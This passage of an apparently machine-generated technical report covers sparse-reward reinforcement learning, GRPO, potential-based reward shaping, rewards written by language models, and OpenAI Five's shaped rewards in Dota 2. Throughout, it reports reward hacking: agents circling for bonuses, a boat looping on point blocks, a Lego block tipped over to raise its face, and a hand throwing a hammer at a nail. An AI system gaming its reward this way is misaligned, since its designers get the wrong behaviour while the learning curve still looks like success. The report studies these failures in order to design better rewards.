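# Reward shaping and pretrained world models in sparse-reward reinforcement learning

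## Why sparse rewards are hard to learn from

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, a number called the reward scores the outcome, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers have used it to build programs that play Go and control robots, and now use it to improve language models at mathematics and programming. Learning is difficult when the reward is sparse, meaning it is zero except on rare events, usually full success at the end of a task. If the system never succeeds, all its attempts score zero, so training cannot favour one behaviour over another.

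Two methods have made training on sparse rewards work in some cases. Reward shaping adds rewards for partial progress, and pretraining gives the system a model of the world before the reward training starts. Both provide guidance that the task's own reward lacks. If people choose that guidance, they may also be able to predict what the training will produce, but a system that can earn the reward will not necessarily learn what they intended.

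### Policies, rollouts and rewards

The agent is the system being trained, and its environment is whatever it acts on. *Part 1* of OpenAI's online introduction to reinforcement learning defines a policy as the rule an agent uses to decide what to do. The rule is usually a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible action, and the agent picks an action at random according to those probabilities. In a language model, the actions are tokens (words or pieces of words), so the policy is the model's probabilities for the next token. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task by the policy.

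Each step of a rollout gives a reward, which may be zero, and the sum of these rewards is the return. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the agent's aim as choosing the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. Many methods discount this sum by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task has no fixed end, but it also shrinks distant rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.37 now if it is 100 steps away, and less than 0.01 if it is 500 steps away.

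There are several ways to search for that policy. The one that matters most for language models is the policy gradient, which goes back to an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. It runs the current policy to collect a batch of rollouts. For every action in a rollout it works out how the network's parameters would have to change to make that action more likely, and it multiplies this change by the rollout's return R. Averaging over the batch gives the direction of the next small update:

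gradient ≈ average over rollouts of [ R × Σ ∇ log π(action | state) ]

Here π(action | state) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took, and ∇ marks the change in parameters that would raise that probability fastest. Because R multiplies every term, the estimated gradient is zero if every rollout in the batch returns zero. The policy then doesn't change, however much computation the rollouts used.

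The method also learns only from the policy's own attempts. The policy is never shown a correct solution, so it has to find one by chance. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a self-published book by a practitioner, writes that "RL cannot teach from scratch." This is a fair description of a single update with a success-only reward, but it does not address how far a long series of updates can move a policy from its starting point.

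### Scoring attempts against their group

Raw returns are a noisy signal because a mediocre attempt at an easy problem can score higher than a good attempt at a hard one. Most methods therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of the policy's expected return, and call the difference the advantage. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, gets its baseline from an additional network that is typically about as large as the policy.

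*DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization or GRPO. The policy makes a whole group of attempts at the same question, and the group's mean reward serves as the baseline. The advantage of attempt i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

and every token in the attempt receives that same number. DeepSeek sampled 64 attempts per question. Groups of 16 are common since: *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses 16, and so does the recipe that Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*, give for a language model from the company Zyphra.

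GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of attempts, so it learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and one attempt in a group of 16 is correct. The mean is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.24, so the correct attempt gets an advantage of about +3.9 and each wrong one about −0.26. The update pushes hard toward the success and lightly away from each failure. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The same happens if all 16 succeed. *DAPO* scores a wrong answer as −1 instead of 0, but the advantages are still zero when every attempt fails.

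Groups with equal rewards are common. *EP-GRPO* (2026) analyses a run on MATH, a set of competition problems, with groups of 8. It finds zero spread in the rewards at about 59% of 16,882 training steps, rising from 54% early in the run to 62% late. *Selective Rollout* (2026) reports equal rewards in about 40% of groups for a model trained on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based environment. In one run in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), the share peaked at 85%.

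These figures need careful interpretation, because a group's rewards can be equal when the policy always solves a problem as well as when it never does. *DAPO* reports that the number of fully solved prompts kept growing during training, which could account for some of the rise on MATH. A high share of equal-reward groups also doesn't show that a run has failed. Verma describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained on hard competition mathematics for which 70% of steps showed zero reward. He nearly stopped the run because it looked broken, but the model was learning steadily from the remaining steps. Groups with equal rewards waste computation, but they prevent learning only when there are hardly any other groups.

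### How rare is too rare

If a policy solves a problem with probability p and the attempts are independent, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds, 1 − (1 − p)^k, is called pass@k. *I-SDPO* (2026) calculates that, in groups of 16 attempts, about 18.5% of groups contain no success at p = 0.1, and only 0.33% at p = 0.3. Even a 10% success rate therefore gives most groups at least one success.

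If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 1/1,000, the chance of any success in a group of 16 is 1 − 0.999^16, or about 1.6%. (For small p, this is close to the group size times p.) The other 98.4% of groups contribute nothing to the update. A *DAPO* batch has 512 prompts with 16 attempts each, so if every prompt were this hard, about eight groups would contribute. Groups of 64 would raise the share of groups that contribute to only 6.2%, and would take four times as many attempts per prompt.

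Long tasks reach such odds easily. Take a task of 50 steps that succeeds only if every step is right.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing all 50 | Groups of 16 with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.0014% | 0.02% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 7.9% |
| 95% | 7.7% | 72% |
| 99% | 61% | over 99.9% |

A policy that is right 90% of the time at each step finishes the task about once in 200 attempts. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the policy never repairs one. Agents that notice and undo their errors will do better than the table shows, and agents whose early errors mislead them later will do worse. As per-step accuracy rises from 80% to 95%, the task goes from practically unlearnable with this reward to a good source of signal, so a modest difference in the starting policy can decide whether training works at all.

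An average success rate can hide a lack of mixed outcomes on individual problems. If a policy always solves one of ten problems and never solves the other nine, its average is 10%, but no group of attempts at the same problem contains both successes and failures. Problems on which every sampled attempt fails are called zero-reward problems, and whether training can ever lead a policy to solve them is an empirical question.

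When a rare success does turn up, the policy still moves slowly. PPO and GRPO both clip their updates, commonly so that one update has no incentive to move a token's probability by more than about 20% of its old value. *DAPO* gives the example of a token with probability 0.01, which can then rise to only 0.012. At that pace it takes at least 22 updates to reach 0.5, and each of them needs a fresh success that uses the token. (*DAPO* loosens the upper limit to 28% for this reason.)

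One response is to discard the empty groups. *DAPO* keeps sampling until its batch is full of prompts that the policy solves sometimes but not always. This keeps the batch useful, but it drops problems with no successes. Keeping such a problem can take many attempts. By the formula in *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), getting both a success and a failure on one prompt takes 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 attempts on average, or about 1,000 when the success rate p is 1/1,000.

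Another approach is a curriculum, which means training on easier problems before harder ones. If p is the pass rate, the expected variance of 0-or-1 rewards in a group is proportional to p(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.5 and is 250 times smaller at p = 1/1,000. For one stage of their training, Washbourne and colleagues therefore set the starting difficulty of each task generator near a 50% pass rate and lower it one step whenever every attempt in a group fails. This method requires easier versions of a task that lead up to the hard one, and many worthwhile tasks don't have them.

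### Delay, rarity and mismatch

The term "sparse" covers two difficulties that can occur separately, and a third difficulty is unrelated to sparseness. All three separate the behaviour people want from the reward.

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists delayed rewards, which arrive long after the actions that earned them, and sparse rewards as separate problems. A game-playing policy that wins half its games has plenty of successes to learn from, but a reward given only at the end doesn't show which moves won the game. GRPO gives every token of an attempt the same advantage, so it reinforces a blunder in a winning attempt as much as the move that saved the game. Over enough rollouts the good moves stand out because they appear more often in wins, but longer tasks require more rollouts. In the first reinforcement learning stage for ZAYA1-8B, the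 median response reached about 17,600 tokens, and the task reward for each response was a single 0 or 1.

The further the wanted behaviour is from what the starting policy does, the rarer the reward. A combination lock opens as soon as the code is right, so its reward has no delay, but someone guessing at random will still take a very long time to open it. The arithmetic above concerns only rarity, so a faster reward would not change it.

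Mismatch is the difference between what the reward measures and what its designers wanted. For example, if they want a program that sorts any list but reward it for passing five tests, a program that prints five stored answers receives the full reward. This can happen even when rewards are prompt and frequent and the learning algorithm works as designed. Earning the reward in a way the designers did not intend is usually called reward hacking.

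Delayed or rare rewards stop learning, or slow it until continuing is impractical. When the reward does not match the intended task, the agent learns the wrong behaviour. A policy that never finds the reward produces a flat learning curve, which is easy to notice. A policy that has found a loophole produces a rising curve, as does one that has learned the task, so someone has to look at the behaviour to tell them apart.

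### Two aids, and two meanings of "world model"

Reward shaping adds rewards for apparent progress to the reward for the task. This turns a sparse reward into a dense one, which varies along the way or gives partial credit, so sixteen failures can receive different scores. For example, it might reward a robot for moving closer to its target or a program for passing some of its tests. The added reward can also be a process reward, which scores the individual steps of an attempt, whereas an outcome reward depends only on the final result. Shaping can help with both delay and rarity, but it risks mismatch, because apparent progress may not be real progress. Verma warns that a reward with a range of values can be gamed in more ways. One restricted form, potential-based shaping, adds only the discounted change in a score of the state and provably leaves the optimal policies unchanged, but most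 shaping used in practice has no such guarantee.

The other aid is knowledge acquired before the reward training begins. Its source is called a world model, a term used for two different things. In the explicit sense, a world model is a learned simulator, a network that predicts what follows from an action in a given situation. A policy can practise inside it, where attempts use few resources and crashes do no damage. The simulator does not by itself make each attempt more likely to succeed, but it can make a thousand failed attempts practical. The characteristic risk is model exploitation, in which the policy earns reward by exploiting the simulator's errors, in ways that fail in the real environment.

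An implicit world model is a pretrained prior, the knowledge and habits that a network has from earlier training on text, video or demonstrations. It affects which actions the policy tries, and therefore p, without having to be queried for explicit predictions. ZAYA1-8B has a vocabulary of 262,272 tokens, so a policy that chose tokens uniformly at random would produce a particular three-token answer about once in 18 quadrillion attempts. The actual model had been through nearly 14 trillion tokens of pretraining and fine-tuning before its first reward, and could begin on problems that it already solved some of the time.

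One system may contain both a simulator and a prior, and a world model can also supply the shaping. *SRPO* (2025) scores failed robot attempts by how close a world-model encoder places them to successful ones, which only works if some attempts have succeeded. Still, the two kinds of model fail differently. A bad simulator rewards behaviour that would fail in reality, whereas a bad prior either makes the right behaviour so unlikely that the policy never tries it, or fills the early attempts with behaviour from the old data, which the reward then reinforces.

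## A simulated bicycle, and shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent in a physics simulation, first to keep a bicycle upright and then to keep it upright while riding to a goal 1,000 metres away. The agent learned with Sarsa(λ), an algorithm that estimates the future reward for each action in each situation and corrects those estimates after every step.

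An agent learning to balance gets frequent feedback, because a beginner falls over constantly and each fall can carry a penalty. Feedback for reaching the goal is rare, because a bicycle that wobbles around at random will practically never reach a point a kilometre away. Randløv and Alstrøm therefore rewarded the agent for progress towards the goal, an idea they borrowed from behavioural psychology, where animal trainers "shape" a behaviour by rewarding steps towards it.

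Randløv and Alstrøm's first version of this reward gave the agent a positive reward for riding towards the goal and no penalty for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles near the start, because it collected reward for half of each lap, lost none during the other half, and could keep circling indefinitely. When they added a penalty for riding away, the agent learned to reach the goal. The learning algorithm had worked correctly both times, since under the first version circling produced more total reward than reaching the goal.

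A simpler case shows the size of the effect. Suppose the goal is five steps away and worth 10, the discount factor γ is 0.99, and the agent gets a bonus of 1 for each step that takes it closer. Walking straight there earns five bonuses and then the 10, for a discounted total of 14.5. Stepping forward and back forever earns a bonus on every second step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ²), or about 50, so the best policy under this reward never reaches the goal. A larger reward for reaching the goal would fix this, but it would have to be about 49, or about 500 with γ = 0.999. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, describe the same error as changing the task from reaching the goal quickly to taking as many steps towards it as possible.

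### Paying only for changes in a score

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards are safe from this problem. The designer picks a function Φ, called the potential, that gives every state a number. It might be the negative of the distance to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives this amount on top of the task's own reward:

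F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem holds that any policy that is optimal with the added reward is also optimal without it, and the reverse. To prove it, take a rollout that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T. With discounting, the shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) that comes out of the second. The same happens with γ²Φ(s₂) in the next pair, and so on down the line. Only the two ends survive:

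total shaping reward = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the rollout ends in a terminal state with potential zero, the first term disappears. If the rollout never ends, the first term shrinks towards zero, provided that Φ is bounded and γ is below 1. Either way, the shaped return equals the original return minus Φ(s₀), which depends only on the start state. For any given start state, shaping therefore shifts the value of every policy by the same amount and doesn't change how the policies rank.

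In the five-step example, let Φ be the negative of the distance. The first step forward then gives a reward of 5 − 0.99 × 4 = 1.04, and the step back gives −0.95. Pacing forever is worth 5, and going straight to the goal is worth 14.6. Without shaping, the two policies are worth 0 and 9.6, so shaping adds exactly 5 to each. Each round trip of pacing still gives a net reward of about 0.1, but the total can never exceed 5.

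The potential must be zero at every state where an episode can end, including failures, and this condition is easy to overlook. If we subtract 20 from every potential in the example, including the goal's, pacing forever is worth 25 and going straight is worth only 15.6, because arriving brings a discounted penalty of 19 that an agent can avoid by never arriving. If we then set only the goal's potential back to zero, pacing is still worth 25 but going straight is worth 34.6, so the order is right again. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, credit the condition to a 2017 paper by Marek Grześ.

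*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that the potential form is necessary unless the designer knows more about the environment, because any other added reward may lead to suboptimal policies. Some other bonuses are still harmless in particular tasks. In the example above, a bonus of 1 per step closer does no harm if the goal is worth 100. But the designer has to check, and the result depends on details such as the discount factor and the size of the goal's reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extended this work by describing all the reward transformations that preserve the optimal policies of a particular task.

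### The potential as a first guess

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that this kind of shaping amounts to giving the learner some knowledge before it starts. His proof concerns Q-learning, a close relative of the bicycle's algorithm. A Q-learner keeps a table with a number Q(s, a) for every state s and action a, which estimates the future reward from taking that action there. After each step it moves the estimate towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next action. With a shaping reward, the error it corrects is

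r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The terms can go in a different order:

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

This is the error of a learner that gets no shaping reward but starts with Φ(s) added to each of its estimates. Given the same experiences, the two learners make identical corrections. They also choose actions with identical probabilities if the choice depends only on differences between the estimates for one state, as it does in the usual methods. Wiewiora notes that the result extends to Sarsa, and advises anyone with a table of discrete states to set the initial values instead of using a shaping reward.

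For such learners, the report's two aids are the same thing. A potential is a prior belief about how good each state is, which training then corrects. The equivalence is exact for tables, but a neural network has no table entries, and Wiewiora suggests that shaping may still help somewhat when states are continuous. The advice to put knowledge into the starting point has wider support. Knox reports that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook, recommend putting hints about good behaviour into the initial policy or initial value estimates, and keeping the reward for what the designer wants achieved.

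The equivalence also explains why a potential can preserve the optimal policy and still make learning very slow. Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that in goal-reaching tasks, a learner whose initial estimates are too low may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal even once. In deterministic environments, estimates that start too high keep this time polynomial.

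Suppose that in a variant of the five-step example the path runs into a dead end two steps from the goal, and the way round leads back through states farther from the goal. With Φ equal to minus the distance, the shaping reward is 0.02 for each step spent waiting in the dead end and −0.97 for moving back. A learner that follows its current estimates will stay there until random exploration takes it all the way round. Now add 10 to the potential of every state except the goal, which leaves the optimal policy the same. Waiting now gives −0.08 a step, so the estimate for waiting keeps falling until moving back looks better and the learner leaves the dead end.

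So the theorem doesn't guarantee fast learning or show how to find a good potential. It also concerns the optimal policy, and training often ends with a different one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Irpan (2018) describes HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner rewarded for its forward speed. In one run it ended up on its back and learned to push itself along in that position. Irpan guesses that early exploration favoured falling forward, then flipping over, and by then it was easier to get better at moving on its back than to learn to stand. Running upright would have earned more reward, but the agent never learned to do it. Irpan considers this kind of failure much more common than reward hacking.

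Finally, the theorem shows that potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of policies under any task reward, so shaping does not correct a task reward that fails to express what the designer wants.

### Hand-written rewards in deep reinforcement learning

In the 2010s, researchers who combined reinforcement learning with large neural networks encountered the same problem as in the bicycle simulation. The best-known case is CoastRunners, a video game in which boats race round a course. OpenAI trained an agent on the game's points, some of which come from objects along the track. According to DeepMind (2020), the boat went in circles and kept hitting the same green blocks. Irpan explains that collecting these blocks earned more points than finishing the race.

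DeepMind classes the boat as a case of shaping that is not potential-based, and that seems right. A potential equal to the share of the course completed would have rewarded the agent once for each stretch and taken the reward back if the boat reversed. The agent would still have needed a separate reward for finishing, because without a task reward, potential-based shaping gives every policy from a given start the same value, leaving no reason to race. OpenAI's *faulty reward functions* discusses a different remedy, inferring the reward for a new game from the rewards of many similar ones. OpenAI adds that this could also fail, because an agent trained on games where leaving the road does little harm might behave the same way where leaving the road is dangerous.

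In another case, from Irpan's essay, a robot arm had to pick up a red Lego block and stack it on a blue one. Part of the reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and in some runs the policy learned to tip the block over, which raises that face without lifting the block. If the height had been used as a potential, the agent would have lost any reward gained from tipping the block by the end of the episode, and the reward for stacking would have determined the best policy. Irpan says that rewarding only a finished stack sometimes works, but that the reward is then often too rare to learn from.

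The potential form would not have helped in some of the other cases. One researcher wanted a simulated hand to hammer in a nail and rewarded it for how far the nail went in, but the hand punched the nail in instead. After the researcher added a reward for picking up the hammer, the hand picked it up and threw it at the nail. The main reward depended on the nail's position and not on how the hammer was used, so no potential could have made the intended motion optimal. In another case, an agent had to navigate a room, and leaving the room ended the episode without a penalty. Most of the rewards inside the room were negative, so the agent learned to leave at once. Irpan heard these two stories from other researchers and had not seen the behaviour himself.

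In research on self-driving cars, few designers seem to have checked their shaping against the theory. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that apply reinforcement learning to self-driving cars, and 13 of them used shaping. Of the eight that Knox's slides describe in detail, none used a recognised safe method or discussed whether the shaping was safe, and only two acknowledged that they were shaping the reward. Seven of nine reward functions tested gave a higher score to a car that drives well and crashes halfway to its destination than to a car that stays parked. In a separate survey of 24 expert practitioners, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They trained a policy, looked at what it did and adjusted the reward.

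### Rewards written by a language model

Much of that trial and error can be automated. Eureka, a 2023 system, has a language model write reward functions as program code, trains policies on hundreds of these candidates in a fast simulator, and uses the results in an evolutionary search for better ones. A related system, Text2Reward, writes dense rewards from a task description, with human feedback. The idea of what progress looks like comes from the language model's pretraining, so a person no longer has to supply it. But the generated code can reward anything, so the guarantee of Ng and colleagues doesn't cover it.

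*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines how such rewards go wrong. Most of its tests use MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds where the agent sees only the cells near it. In DoorKey-8×8, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, wrote the shaping code, and PPO trained a policy with it for 3,000 episodes. In the refined version, the model could revise its code up to three times after short trial runs, with automatic warnings about likely faults. The table gives the success rate over the last 100 episodes, averaged over ten runs.

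| Task | No shaping | Model's first attempt | After revision | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Shaping lets the agent solve DoorKey-8×8, where it almost never succeeds without it. On LavaGap and FourRooms, where the agent already succeeds fairly often without help, every shaped version does worse on average than no shaping. Nothing works on BlockedUnlockPickup, which requires moving a ball out of the way before the key and door. The 58.3% also combines very different results, since some of the model's first attempts led to near-perfect policies and others to almost complete failure. Wang and colleagues found that nearly all the variation on this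 task came from which reward the model happened to write, and hardly any from chance in training.

One of the failures resembled the one Randløv and Alstrøm had seen. The model had written a bonus of 0.02 for every forward step, and the agent walked in circles collecting it and reached the goal in about 5% of episodes. Wang and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, so a long unbroken run of forward steps is worth up to 0.02/0.01 = 2, while the reward for reaching the goal in MiniGrid is at most 1. The other common fault was getting details of the environment wrong, for example by using the wrong number for an action. It disappeared when the prompt described the interface completely.

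It is less clear that diagnosis and revision caused the improvement. Most of the benefit may come from telling the model in advance what usually goes wrong. When Wang and colleagues gave the model only the success rate and average reward and asked for a better reward function, success fell to 68.6% on DoorKey-8×8 and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. Adding a fixed list of common mistakes, with no diagnosis of the particular run, recovered much of the loss, bringing success to 87.6% and 70.7%. They then compared first attempts and revisions under the same full instructions, using three language models on two tasks. None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In a smaller test, switching off the detector for reward hacking raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%, apparently because the detector had been flagging useful rewards by mistake.

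Wang and colleagues say that their rewards are not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. A bonus that the agent can collect only once, such as 0.2 for picking up the key, prevents endless circling, but it is still not potential-based. An agent that picks up the key and then gives up keeps the 0.2. With a potential, it would lose the bonus when the episode ended.

### Models that write only the potential

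Other designs from 2026 keep the formula fixed and use the model only to supply Φ. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) use OpenAI's GPT-4o to split a robot task into subtasks and write a Python function that measures overall progress from the robot's state. The reward is the discounted change in progress plus a bonus for success. The progress score comes from ordinary code, unlike the scores from the similarly named process reward models, which rate a language model's reasoning steps. On two difficult simulated tasks, pulling an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, the method succeeded nearly 100% of the time, while earlier methods with language models stayed below 15%.

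The potential may not account for all of this large gap, because the policy also receives a description of its current subtask, which a plain learner or one trained with a rival reward function would not get. Zhang and colleagues overstate Wiewiora's equivalence when they present it as proof that their reward speeds up convergence. The equivalence shows only that the potential acts like a set of starting estimates. Whether those estimates help depends on how well GPT-4o measures progress, and the evidence for that comes from the experiments. Their formula also makes no exception for terminal states, so if an episode ends while measured progress is high, the agent keeps part of the shaping reward. This should usually favour success, since progress is highest there, but the exact guarantee no longer applies.

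Müller and Kudenko explicitly set the potential of terminal states to zero. For other states, their system shows a small vision-language model pairs of camera images and asks which image is closer to the goal. A network trained on the answers scores each state, and the system maps the score into a range from 0 to 0.9 to make the potential. The reward for reaching the goal is 1, so even after subtracting the previous state's potential, the final step gives a reward of at least 0.1, and the agent still has an immediate incentive to finish. The potential keeps changing as the network learns, which later theory allows.

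They chose a small model because querying it thousands of times takes little compute, and they accept that its answers are often wrong. In a system that uses the model's preferences directly as the reward, wrong answers can change which policy is best. They argue that if the preferences are used as a potential instead, wrong answers only reduce the gain in learning speed. In simulated robot and kitchen tasks, they found that the noisy answers still made learning faster. But their argument understates the risk, because Wiewiora's warning about low starting estimates means that a bad enough potential could make learning slower than no shaping at all, possibly so slow that the agent never finds the goal in the time available.

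Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, make the strongest claim for this approach, that a language model's progress scores can be wrong in any way without changing the optimal policy. They offer a proof and a small check on a chain of three states, where the optimal policy is the same under four different potentials, one with values up to 20 times the size of the task's rewards. They do not claim to beat other methods on any benchmark.

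Their full system is more complicated than that chain, and the proof has a gap when the subgoal changes. The language model lists subgoals, such as finding a key and then opening a door, and scores the agent's progress on the current subgoal g. The shaping reward is γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g). While the subgoal stays the same, the terms cancel as in the original proof. But when the agent finds the key, the last reward of that stage includes a high score for "find the key", and the next reward subtracts a low score for "open the door". These scores don't cancel, so the agent keeps a net bonus for completing the subgoal. The system also revises its plan at regular intervals and after failures, and each revision could leave another mismatch. Like the one-off bonus for the key, the system therefore isn't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. The remedy is to score the new state against the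 new subgoal g′, as γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g), and set Φ to zero at the end of the episode. The terms then cancel even when the subgoal changes.

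## Strategy games: Dota 2, StarCraft II and Go

Between 2017 and 2019, OpenAI and DeepMind trained programs to play several strategy games at a level that few or no people could match. The reward that mattered in each game was the win, which comes once, after hundreds or thousands of decisions. OpenAI's program for Dota 2 was trained with a hand-written shaping reward that was not guaranteed to preserve the best policy. DeepMind's program for StarCraft II relied on records of human games, and its programs for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) used neither.

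### Self-play as a source of reward

All of these programs learned by self-play, in which an agent plays against copies of itself. If draws are impossible, one copy wins each game, so the policy wins half its games however good or bad it is. A win-or-lose reward is most informative at that success rate. A beginner who faced only champions would lose every game and learn nothing from the results.

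In self-play, the opponent improves at the same rate as the agent, so the training also provides a curriculum that nobody has to write. OpenAI (2018) calls this a "natural curriculum" for exploring Dota 2. In the first games, the heroes (the game's characters) wander aimlessly. After several days of training, they consistently use basic human strategies.

Self-play makes reward frequent but doesn't shorten the delay between an action and its reward. A win doesn't show that the agent plays well, because its opponent may play just as badly. Training can also cycle through the same strategies if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. To prevent this, OpenAI's Dota 2 agent played 20% of its games against older versions of itself.

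### Dota 2 and a hand-written reward

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes each try to destroy a building in the other team's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained an agent, OpenAI Five, to play it. A game lasts about 45 minutes and the agent acts on every fourth frame, so it makes about 20,000 decisions per game, while chess usually takes about 80 moves and Go about 150.

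Discounting makes a reward at that distance almost worthless. Early in training, OpenAI used a discount factor of about 0.9993 per decision, so at the start of a 45-minute game a win was worth less than a millionth of its face value. The agent needed something nearer to learn from. Members of the team who knew the game wrote a list of rewards at the start of the project and later made only minor changes to it. These are some of the main ones:

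| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | The hero concerned |
| Gaining experience | 0.002 per point | The hero concerned |
| Dying | −1 | The hero concerned |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero concerned |

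Killing an enemy brings the agent a lot of gold and experience, and the penalty for the kill only reduces the total reward. For destroying a building, the agent earns two-thirds of the reward gradually as the building loses health and the rest when it falls.

OpenAI then adjusted these rewards in three ways. First, it made them zero-sum by subtracting the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward, so equal gains by the two teams cancel out. Otherwise, two copies of the agent could both have earned high rewards by leaving each other alone and collecting gold, much as the simulated bicycle did by riding in circles.

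The second adjustment multiplied every reward except the one for the result by 0.6^(T/10), where T is the number of minutes played. Heroes grow much stronger during a game and earn more rewards towards the end, so without this factor the learning would have concentrated on the late game. The factor also shrinks the other rewards relative to a win. At the start of the game, destroying a barracks is worth more than winning, but after 45 minutes it is worth only about 0.6, while a win is still worth 5.

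The third was a number τ between 0 and 1, called team spirit, which sets how far the heroes share their rewards. If ρ_i is what hero i earned and ρ̄ is the team's average, the hero receives

r_i = (1 − τ)ρ_i + τρ̄

Suppose one hero earns a reward of 1 and the other four earn nothing. With τ = 0 the first hero keeps the whole reward, and with τ = 1 all five get 0.2. OpenAI wanted the heroes to act for the team, which calls for τ = 1, but a low value worked better early in training because it gave each hero clearer feedback on its own actions. OpenAI therefore raised τ during training.

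Berner and colleagues say that they modelled this reward loosely on potential-based shaping and that its guarantee does not apply. This is because the agent keeps, for example, the reward for gaining gold even after it spends or loses the gold, whereas potential-based shaping would deduct that reward.

OpenAI Five began with random parameters and trained for ten months. OpenAI (2019) reports that it played about 45,000 years of Dota 2 in that time. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, though that figure includes 3,140 games that the human players abandoned. The agent supported only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and hand-written scripts chose which items to buy.

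### Training Dota agents on wins alone

OpenAI twice tested training without the shaping, first on a simpler version of the game with one player on each side. An agent trained only on wins and losses reached the level of semi-professional players, though learning took about ten times as long and partly stalled along the way. It reached 70 on TrueSkill, a rating system for players, while OpenAI's best shaped agent reached 90. Irpan (2017), in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*, had written that success with only a win-or-lose reward "barely kisses the realm of possibility," and had correctly guessed that OpenAI shaped the reward for the one-on-one agent it had revealed.

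The later test used the full five-a-side game at a small scale. On the TrueSkill scale for that game, random play scores 0, and a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of the time. The agent trained only on game results reached 155, well above the roughly 100 of a hand-coded program. Berner and colleagues call this surprising and report that the agent needed far more experience than one trained with shaping. It played the opening less well but had learned to coordinate fights later in the game.

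The comparison changed the discount factor as well as the reward. The agent trained on results alone used a factor of 0.99996, which keeps about 45% of a win's value across 20,000 decisions. That change was sensible, since the original factor would have left a distant win with almost no value, but it means that the experiment does not isolate the effect of the shaping rewards. OpenAI also did not run the win-or-lose reward at full scale, so nobody knows whether an agent trained only on wins could match the score of 254 reached by the version of OpenAI Five that beat OG.

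Berner and colleagues write that the additional rewards were important for successful training, but their experiment supports only the narrower claim that the rewards made learning much faster. The agent could learn without them, probably because of self-play. The game also helps, because each side has a stream of computer-controlled soldiers that march on the enemy base whatever the heroes do, so even aimless play should produce a winner.

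Shaping had some effect on how the agents played. At one stage all five heroes stayed together in one of the three lanes that connect the bases, which brought more reward in the short term but gave up the resources in the other two lanes. OpenAI added a penalty for leaving an assigned lane, but it had little benefit in a later test. Maximizing the shaped reward was also not quite the same as maximizing the chance of winning. While debugging, a team member set 128 of the network's parameters to zero, and the modified agent won about 55% of its games against the original. Its shaped reward was about the same, which Berner and colleagues think is why training had never produced the improvement.

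### StarCraft II and the human record

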